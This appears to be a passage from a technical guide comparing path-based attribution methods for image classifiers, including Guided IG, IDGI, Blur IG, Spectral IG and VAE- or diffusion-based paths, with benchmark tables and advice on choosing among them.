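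1. **Choose the sample.** Include images with large and small evidence for the class, and some with none, such as healthy patients. For medical images, include every scanner or laboratory. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) warns that IG maps computed with too few steps can be sensitive to differences in staining and scanners. The number of images needed is roughly $(2s/d)^2$, where $d$ is the smallest difference in score that matters and $s$ is how much the difference between two methods varies from image to image. To detect a difference of 0.03, that means 45 images if $s$ is 0.1 and 178 if $s$ is 0.2. Set aside a second sample of the same size.

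2. **Compute six maps per image.** Use IG, GIG(0) and GIG(20), each with two baselines. One baseline can be black. The other should suit the data, such as the average colour, a blurred copy or a normal example. Give GIG(20) about 420 steps, so that each of its 21 segments gets 20, and check completeness for every map. Explain the same output throughout. Kim and colleagues found that switching from the class probability to the logit lowered the DiffID of their own method by 0.129 on average, more than any gap between IG and Guided IG in their main comparison.

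3. **Look at the path.** For a few images, plot the class score along the GIG(0) path and view the image where the score peaks. If an image without the disease gets a high disease score partway, the path is creating false evidence, and GIG(0) is unsuitable however clean its maps look.

4. **Score the maps.** Delete and restore pixels in order of attribution, with two different ways of filling the gaps. If annotations exist, compute the localisation score too, leaving out any black surround. Score a random map and an edge detector in the same way. If the random map does as well as the attribution methods, the test can't rank them and needs replacing.

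5. **Compare each version of Guided IG with the better of the two IG baselines.** Comparing it only with black-baseline IG could credit the path with an improvement that a different baseline would also bring. Look at the differences image by image as well as on average, because a few small lesions that vanish from the map may matter more than a cleaner background everywhere else.

6. **Repeat the winning comparison on the second sample.** The best of several settings always looks a little better than it is on the images used to choose it. If Guided IG's lead disappears, use IG with the better baseline. If GIG(0) and GIG(20) score about equally but highlight different places, change those pixels in the image and see which ones affect the prediction.

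## Choosing between Guided IG and other ways to reduce noise

Guided IG reduces speckle by changing the order in which pixels move. Some other methods average several maps, correct each step of the sum or give some steps more weight. Others take a different path, such as one from a blurred photograph to a sharp one, or use a generative model to keep the intermediate images realistic. In tests from 2026, several of these methods, including the older Blur IG, scored higher than Guided IG.

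### Averaging maps and grouping pixels

SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the photograph:

$$\bar A_i(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} A_i(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

Here $\varepsilon_k$ is the noise in copy $k$. Averaging over $n$ copies shrinks speckle that varies independently between them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so 25 copies cut it to a fifth, but speckle that appears in every copy remains. The averaged attributions sum to the average score for the noisy copies minus $F(x')$. This equals $F(x)-F(x')$ only if the noise leaves the score unchanged on average.

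XRAI turns a pixel map into a ranking of regions. It cuts the photograph into overlapping segments of several sizes and starts with an empty region $M$. It then repeatedly adds the segment $s$ whose new pixels have the highest average attribution:

$$\text{gain}(s) = \frac{1}{|s\setminus M|}\sum_{i\in s\setminus M} A_i$$

Averaging attributions over a segment cancels much of the positive and negative speckle, but it also dilutes small features. If a lesion covers 10 pixels of a 400-pixel segment and the rest has no attribution, the segment's average is a fortieth of the lesion's average.

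### Correcting each step

IDGI, which discards the part of each step that leaves the output unchanged, works with any path. At each step, it measures the change in output $d$ and divides it among the pixels in proportion to their squared slopes:

$$A_i \leftarrow A_i + \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,d$$

In the earlier example, two pixels rise together with slopes of 5 and −4 while the output rises by 1. IG attributes +5 and −4 to them, and IDGI attributes 0.61 and 0.39. The IDGI map is less noisy, but the second pixel now seems to support the class, although it pushed the score down.

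IDGI's formula ignores how far each pixel moved, so even pixels that didn't move get some of the credit. On Guided IG's path, this restores some of the credit lost by pixels that the output depends on. Guided IG alone gives $y$ zero credit for both $xy+0.01x$, where the output depends on $y$, and $x+3x(1-x)y$, where $y$ has no effect on the finished image. Adding IDGI gives $y$ about 0.21 in the first case and only about 0.08 in the second.

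Yang and colleagues added IDGI to IG, Guided IG and Blur IG on 11 ImageNet networks, and the scores of all three methods rose on every network. With IDGI, IG had a higher localisation score than Guided IG on all 11. On DenseNet121, IG scored 0.662 and Guided IG 0.660 without IDGI, but 0.798 and 0.722 with it. The guided path therefore seems to add nothing once IDGI has corrected each step, at least with the default settings that Yang and colleagues used.

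IDGI's attributions sum to exactly $F(x)-F(x')$ with any number of steps, because each step distributes exactly the change in output, $d$, across the pixels. The completeness check therefore can't detect when there are too few steps. Singhi and Kumari (2024), in *Strengthening Interpretability*, repeated the IDGI experiments on ten networks and mostly confirmed the original results. When they varied the number of steps from 8 to 128 for IG and Blur IG, adding IDGI made the results more sensitive to the number of steps. They attribute this to IDGI's assumption that the output changes linearly along the gradient $g$ for a distance of $d/|g|$, which is accurate only if $d$ is small. A better check is to double the steps and compare the maps pixel by pixel.

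Singhi and Kumari also noticed stark visual differences between Guided IG maps computed on a GPU and on a CPU. Rounding differences could cause this by changing the order of nearly tied pixels. A report on a Guided IG map should therefore state the hardware too.

### Reweighting the straight path

Path-Sampled IG averages IG maps over baselines drawn from the straight path itself. Kamalov and colleagues prove that this is the same as weighting the gradients along one path:

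$$A_i = \int_0^1 G(\alpha)\,g_i(\alpha)\,v_i\,d\alpha$$

Here $g_i(\alpha)$ is the slope for pixel $i$ and $v_i=x_i-x'_i$ is its constant speed. The weight $G(\alpha)$ is the probability that a sampled baseline lies before the point $\alpha$, because only paths from those baselines pass through that point. If the baselines are spread evenly, $G(\alpha)=\alpha$. The method therefore needs no more gradients than IG.

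The attributions sum to the final output minus the average output along the path. When a logit rises mostly early in the path, as it does on Inception-v3, this difference is only a small part of the total change.

The weighting can also give more attribution to the wrong pixel. For $x+3x(1-x)y$, IG gives 0.5 to each variable, but Path-Sampled IG gives 0 to the bird pixel $x$ and 0.25 to the irrelevant background pixel $y$. The slope for $x$ is positive early on the path and negative later, and the extra weight on the later part makes the two contributions cancel exactly. Without tests on real networks, there is little reason yet to prefer the method for photographs.

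### Changing the path

*Blur IG* starts from a completely blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. The intermediate image with blur $\alpha$ is

$$\gamma(p,q,\alpha) = \sum_{m,n}\frac{1}{\pi\alpha}\,e^{-(m^2+n^2)/\alpha}\;x(p-m,\,q-n)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the position of a pixel. The attribution is the usual path integral as $\alpha$ falls from a large value to zero. The user doesn't need to choose a baseline colour, and a black pixel can receive credit because blurring mixes it with its neighbours. The weakness of this path, according to Kim and colleagues, is that it concentrates attribution on the outline of the object.

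*Spectral IG* also goes from coarse to fine, but derives the order from the photograph. It treats each colour channel of the difference $x-x'$ as a table of numbers. Singular value decomposition splits this table into simple patterns $u_iv_i^\top$ with strengths $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the strongest patterns usually describe large shapes. The path adds them in order of strength:

$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_i \phi_i(\alpha)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

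The factor $\phi_i$ rises from 0 to 1 over a window of width $\omega$ that starts at $(1-\omega)(1-\sigma_i/\sigma_1)$. With the default $\omega=0.4$, the strongest pattern fades in between $\alpha=0$ and $0.4$, a pattern half as strong between $0.3$ and $0.7$, and the weakest between $0.6$ and $1$. With $\omega=1$, all patterns fade in together and the method becomes IG.

The choice of patterns matters. When Kim and colleagues replaced the patterns with three standard ways of separating coarse from fine detail, the average DiffID fell from 0.405 to between 0.273 and 0.351. Raising $\omega$ can also lower DiffID, which fell from 0.342 to 0.230 on ImageNet with ResNet18 when $\omega$ went from 0.5 to 0.6. Kim and colleagues attribute such drops to the path becoming too similar to the straight one. But the path changes only gradually with $\omega$, so this doesn't explain why the score fell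 so suddenly.

Three other methods let the path depend on the network, as Guided IG does:

- *IG²* starts at the photograph and alters it in small gradient steps until the network's internal response resembles its response to an image of another class. The altered image becomes the baseline, and the method sums gradients along the path between the two. It seeks steep gradients, whereas Guided IG avoids them.
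- *SAMP* searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels. It follows one path that removes influential pixels and another that inserts them, whereas Guided IG tends to leave such pixels until last.
- *Geodesic IG*, from *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, uses what *FRInGe* (2026) describes as a geometry induced by the classifier. A step counts as long if it crosses a region with large gradients, so the shortest path goes around such regions. This is close to the aim of Guided IG, but the method looks for a good path as a whole instead of choosing pixels one step at a time.

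### Keeping the intermediate images realistic

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) is a generative model with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a code, and a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* computes the shortest curved path between the codes of the baseline and the photograph, then integrates gradients along the decoded images. The method is also meant to make maps harder to manipulate with deliberately altered images.

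Published scores for Manifold IG don't always come from the same calculation. The version tested in *FRInGe* averages gradients of the class probability instead of multiplying each one by the change in the image. It also starts and ends at the VAE's reconstructions instead of the real images.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, can also supply realistic paths. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) find problems in two methods that use these models. The published algorithm for Denoising Diffusion Path returns a plain average of gradients, so its attributions don't sum to the change in output, and its path isn't guaranteed to end at the photograph. Diffusion Integrated Gradients steers its path with a model trained to predict DiffID, the score used to evaluate the method. In the method's own experiments, it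 keeps 96–99% of its best DiffID without any steering.

### Manifold-Aligned Guided IG

Manifold-Aligned Guided IG applies Guided IG's rule to the numbers in a VAE's code instead of to pixels. Kim, Lim and colleagues presented it in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. One of the VAEs they tested compresses the 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256 photograph into 4,096 numbers.

Their case against Guided IG's intermediate images is geometric. They picture natural images as a curved surface, or *manifold*, in the space of all pixel values. Because Guided IG moves only some pixels at a time, part of each step $\Delta x$ generally points away from the surface. To stay on the surface, that part could be no longer than

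$$\frac{\|\Delta x\|^2}{2\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is larger the more gently the surface bends. For a short step, this limit is far smaller than the step itself, so the image leaves the surface.

The argument applies to a single step from a natural image, but a path from a black image doesn't start at one. IG's straight path also leaves the surface, so the proof doesn't show that Guided IG is worse in this respect. It also doesn't show that unnatural images cause speckle.

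The algorithm works as follows:

1. Encode the baseline and the photograph as codes $z'$ and $z$, and start at $z'$.
2. Decode the current code into an image and compute the slope of the class probability with respect to each number in the code. By the chain rule, this is $J_D^\top\nabla_x F$, where $J_D$ contains the slopes of the decoder's output.
3. Select the 5% of numbers with the smallest absolute slopes.
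4. Move each of them a fixed share of its remaining distance towards its value in $z$.
5. Repeat numbers 2 to 4 until one step is left, then jump to $z$.
6. Replace the first and last decoded images with the real baseline and photograph. Then compute the gradient at each image on the path, multiply it by the change in pixel values to the next, and add up the results.

The final jump can be large because this algorithm lacks Guided IG's schedule, which makes the image cover an equal distance at each step. With 200 steps, each number in the code moves only about ten times on average, and a number whose slope stays large may not move at all before the jump. A single gradient then determines the credit for all the remaining distance.

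Kim, Lim and colleagues observe that attribution builds up mainly near the end of the path, and take this as a sign that attribution arises once the object has formed. The final jump could also produce this pattern. On ResNet18, the probability of the predicted class averaged only 5% along their path and 3% along Guided IG's, so the network didn't recognise the object for most of either path.

The intermediate images do seem more natural. Judged by the network's internal features, 57% fell within the range of real photographs, compared with 40% for Guided IG. The faithfulness scores also improved. Each cell gives DiffID for Guided IG, then for the new method, both from a black baseline:

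| Photographs | ResNet18 | VGG16 | InceptionV1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.254 → 0.271 | 0.284 → 0.326 | 0.277 → 0.328 |
| Pet breeds | 0.363 → 0.464 | 0.556 → 0.591 | 0.359 → 0.431 |
| Flowers | 0.189 → 0.239 | 0.254 → 0.346 | 0.255 → 0.313 |

The new method scores higher in all nine cases, and its smallest gain is on ImageNet with ResNet18. A larger test of that case, using 5,000 photographs, gave a similar gain, from 0.253 to 0.267. The gain came entirely from insertion, as the deletion score got slightly worse, rising from 0.068 to 0.076.

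The result for pets on VGG16 also shows how uncertain such scores are. Kim, Lim and colleagues report 0.556 for Guided IG, but the Spectral IG paper, by the same four researchers, reports 0.471. Both papers list the same number of steps, fraction and baseline, and their scores for IG are almost identical at about 0.526. Guided IG therefore does better than IG in the first paper but worse in the second. An unreported setting, such as the number of anchors, could explain the difference.

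The choice of VAE can cancel the benefit. With the VAE from the image generator Kandinsky 2.1, the method scored 0.236 on ImageNet with ResNet18, below Guided IG's 0.254. That VAE had the lowest reconstruction error of the four tested, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee good attributions. The best result came from a VAE trained on ImageNet. For medical scans, a user would probably need a VAE trained on similar scans and have to check that it doesn't erase small lesions.

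Kim, Lim and colleagues also ran what appears to be the only published randomisation test that includes Guided IG. A higher score means that the map changes more consistently as random weights replace the trained ones. IG scored 0.073, Guided IG 0.308 and the new method 0.625. These results count against the worry that Guided IG's maps mostly copy the photograph, but they don't prove that the maps are more accurate.

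The new method can also reveal cues outside the object. For example, photographs in some classes of the flower dataset often have watermarks, and the method's maps highlight them. It is slower than Guided IG, taking 5.1 seconds per photograph compared with 2.2.

### Are generated paths worth it?

A generated path usually changes the baseline as well as the route, so a better score could come from either. Kavak and Wachinger tested the baseline and the route separately on ImageNet and on pet and flower images, with ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They generated paths with a diffusion model and with PixelDiT, a related model that produces straighter paths. Both turn the photograph into a noise image, which serves as the baseline, and generate a path back to the photograph.

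Replacing the diffusion model's curved path with a straight line between the same two images improved 33 of 48 test results and worsened 3. For PixelDiT, the same change improved 10 results and worsened 13. Swapping the noise images between photographs improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of dataset, network and generator, so matching the baseline to the photograph did not help on that score.

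The best method in the comparison used no generator at all. It averages ordinary IG maps over 16 images of random noise. These are averages over the datasets and networks, with the pointing game only for ImageNet and pets:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher) | Pointing game (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.709 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.820 |
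| Blur IG | 0.203 | 0.302 | 0.840 |
| PixelDiT path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.792 |
| IG, one random baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.806 |
| IG, 16 random baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.851 |

Averaging over 16 random baselines takes 1,600 gradients per map, but even a single random baseline, which takes 100, beats Guided IG on deletion and insertion. Guided IG does better at locating the object. On one localisation measure, the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the object, it scored 0.662, compared with 0.651 for the 16 random baselines.

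In their comparison, Kavak and Wachinger ran Guided IG only from a black baseline, which gives black pixels no credit. But the deletion and insertion tests fill removed pixels with the average colour, so they count black pixels as information. Running Guided IG from the same random images would show how much of its deficit comes from the baseline. Kavak and Wachinger also left out Manifold IG and Manifold-Aligned Guided IG, so their results don't settle whether VAE paths help.

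### How the methods ranked in 2026

The widest comparison of paths is in the Spectral IG paper. Kim and colleagues ran it on ImageNet, with their own method among the contestants:

| Method | DiffID, ResNet18 | DiffID, VGG16 | DiffID, InceptionV3 | ROAD, ResNet18 | Pointing game, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.159 | 0.240 | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.558 |
| Manifold IG | 0.160 | 0.235 | 0.194 | 0.150 | 0.555 |
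| IG² | 0.182 | 0.305 | 0.257 | 0.142 | 0.536 |
| Guided IG | 0.251 | 0.281 | 0.303 | 0.176 | 0.606 |
| SAMP | 0.288 | 0.281 | 0.309 | 0.120 | 0.509 |
| Blur IG | 0.312 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.252 | 0.658 |
| Spectral IG | 0.342 | 0.374 | 0.378 | 0.267 | 0.676 |

Spectral IG and Blur IG take the first two places in every column, so they probably have a real advantage over Guided IG on these photographs, even allowing for the researchers' interest in their own method. The evidence for SAMP is weaker. It beats Guided IG on DiffID with ResNet18 but falls below plain IG on ROAD, which hides the shape of removed regions better than DiffID does. SAMP's high DiffID score may therefore come partly from the shape of the regions it highlights.

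Spectral IG doesn't always have the highest DiffID. With ResNet18, Blur IG has the highest on pets (0.546 against 0.521 for Spectral IG), and SAMP has the highest on flowers (0.275 against 0.253).

Nobody has published a direct comparison of Manifold-Aligned Guided IG with Blur IG or Spectral IG. Its score of 0.271 on ImageNet with ResNet18 would place it between Guided IG and SAMP. Across the six combinations of the three datasets with ResNet18 and VGG16, Blur IG scores higher than Manifold-Aligned Guided IG in four and about the same in another. The scores come from separate papers, so small differences mean little, but they don't clearly justify the extra work of using a VAE.

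Blur IG's lead over Guided IG also depends on the test. Yang and colleagues measured insertion by adding pixels to a black image, and Blur IG scored lower than Guided IG on all 11 networks. Starting from black may favour methods with a black baseline. For new data, the pilot described in the previous section should include both methods.

### Matching the method to the need

If the attributions must add up to the change in output, IG, Guided IG, Blur IG and Spectral IG are all suitable, given enough steps. For Blur IG, the change is measured from the output for the blurred photograph. IDGI's attributions add up exactly with any number of steps, but they don't show which pixels count against the class. SmoothGrad and Path-Sampled IG produce attributions that don't add up to the change in output.

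A user who wants to compare two classes or two networks by subtracting their attribution maps needs a path that doesn't depend on the network. IG, Blur IG and Spectral IG use such paths.

Blur IG and Spectral IG have a speed advantage because software can process their intermediate images in batches. They also don't need a generative model, so they are natural first choices for large numbers of ordinary photographs. IG with a few random baselines is another natural first choice, since any IG program can compute it.

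The choice requires more caution when features are small, because fine details enter late on both the Blur IG and Spectral IG paths and the 2026 comparisons include no medical images. On the retinal photographs from 2021, Guided IG with 20 anchors had one of the highest localisation scores, so it is worth including in any trial on similar data.

If a rough location is enough, Grad-CAM is faster than any path method because it needs only one gradient computation. It takes the channels $C^k$ of the network's last convolutional layer, each of which is a small grid of activations, and weights them by their average slopes $w_k$:

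$$\text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k\,C^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM uses the grid of the final convolutional layer, which in a ResNet has only 7 by 7 cells for a 224-by-224 photograph, each 32 pixels wide. This grid can show whether the network responded to a bird or to the foliage around it, but it is too coarse to single out the beak or a small lesion. Grad-CAM's values don't add up to the class score, and its ReLU removes the evidence against the class. Many vision transformers have no final convolutional layer, so Grad-CAM needs adapting to explain them.
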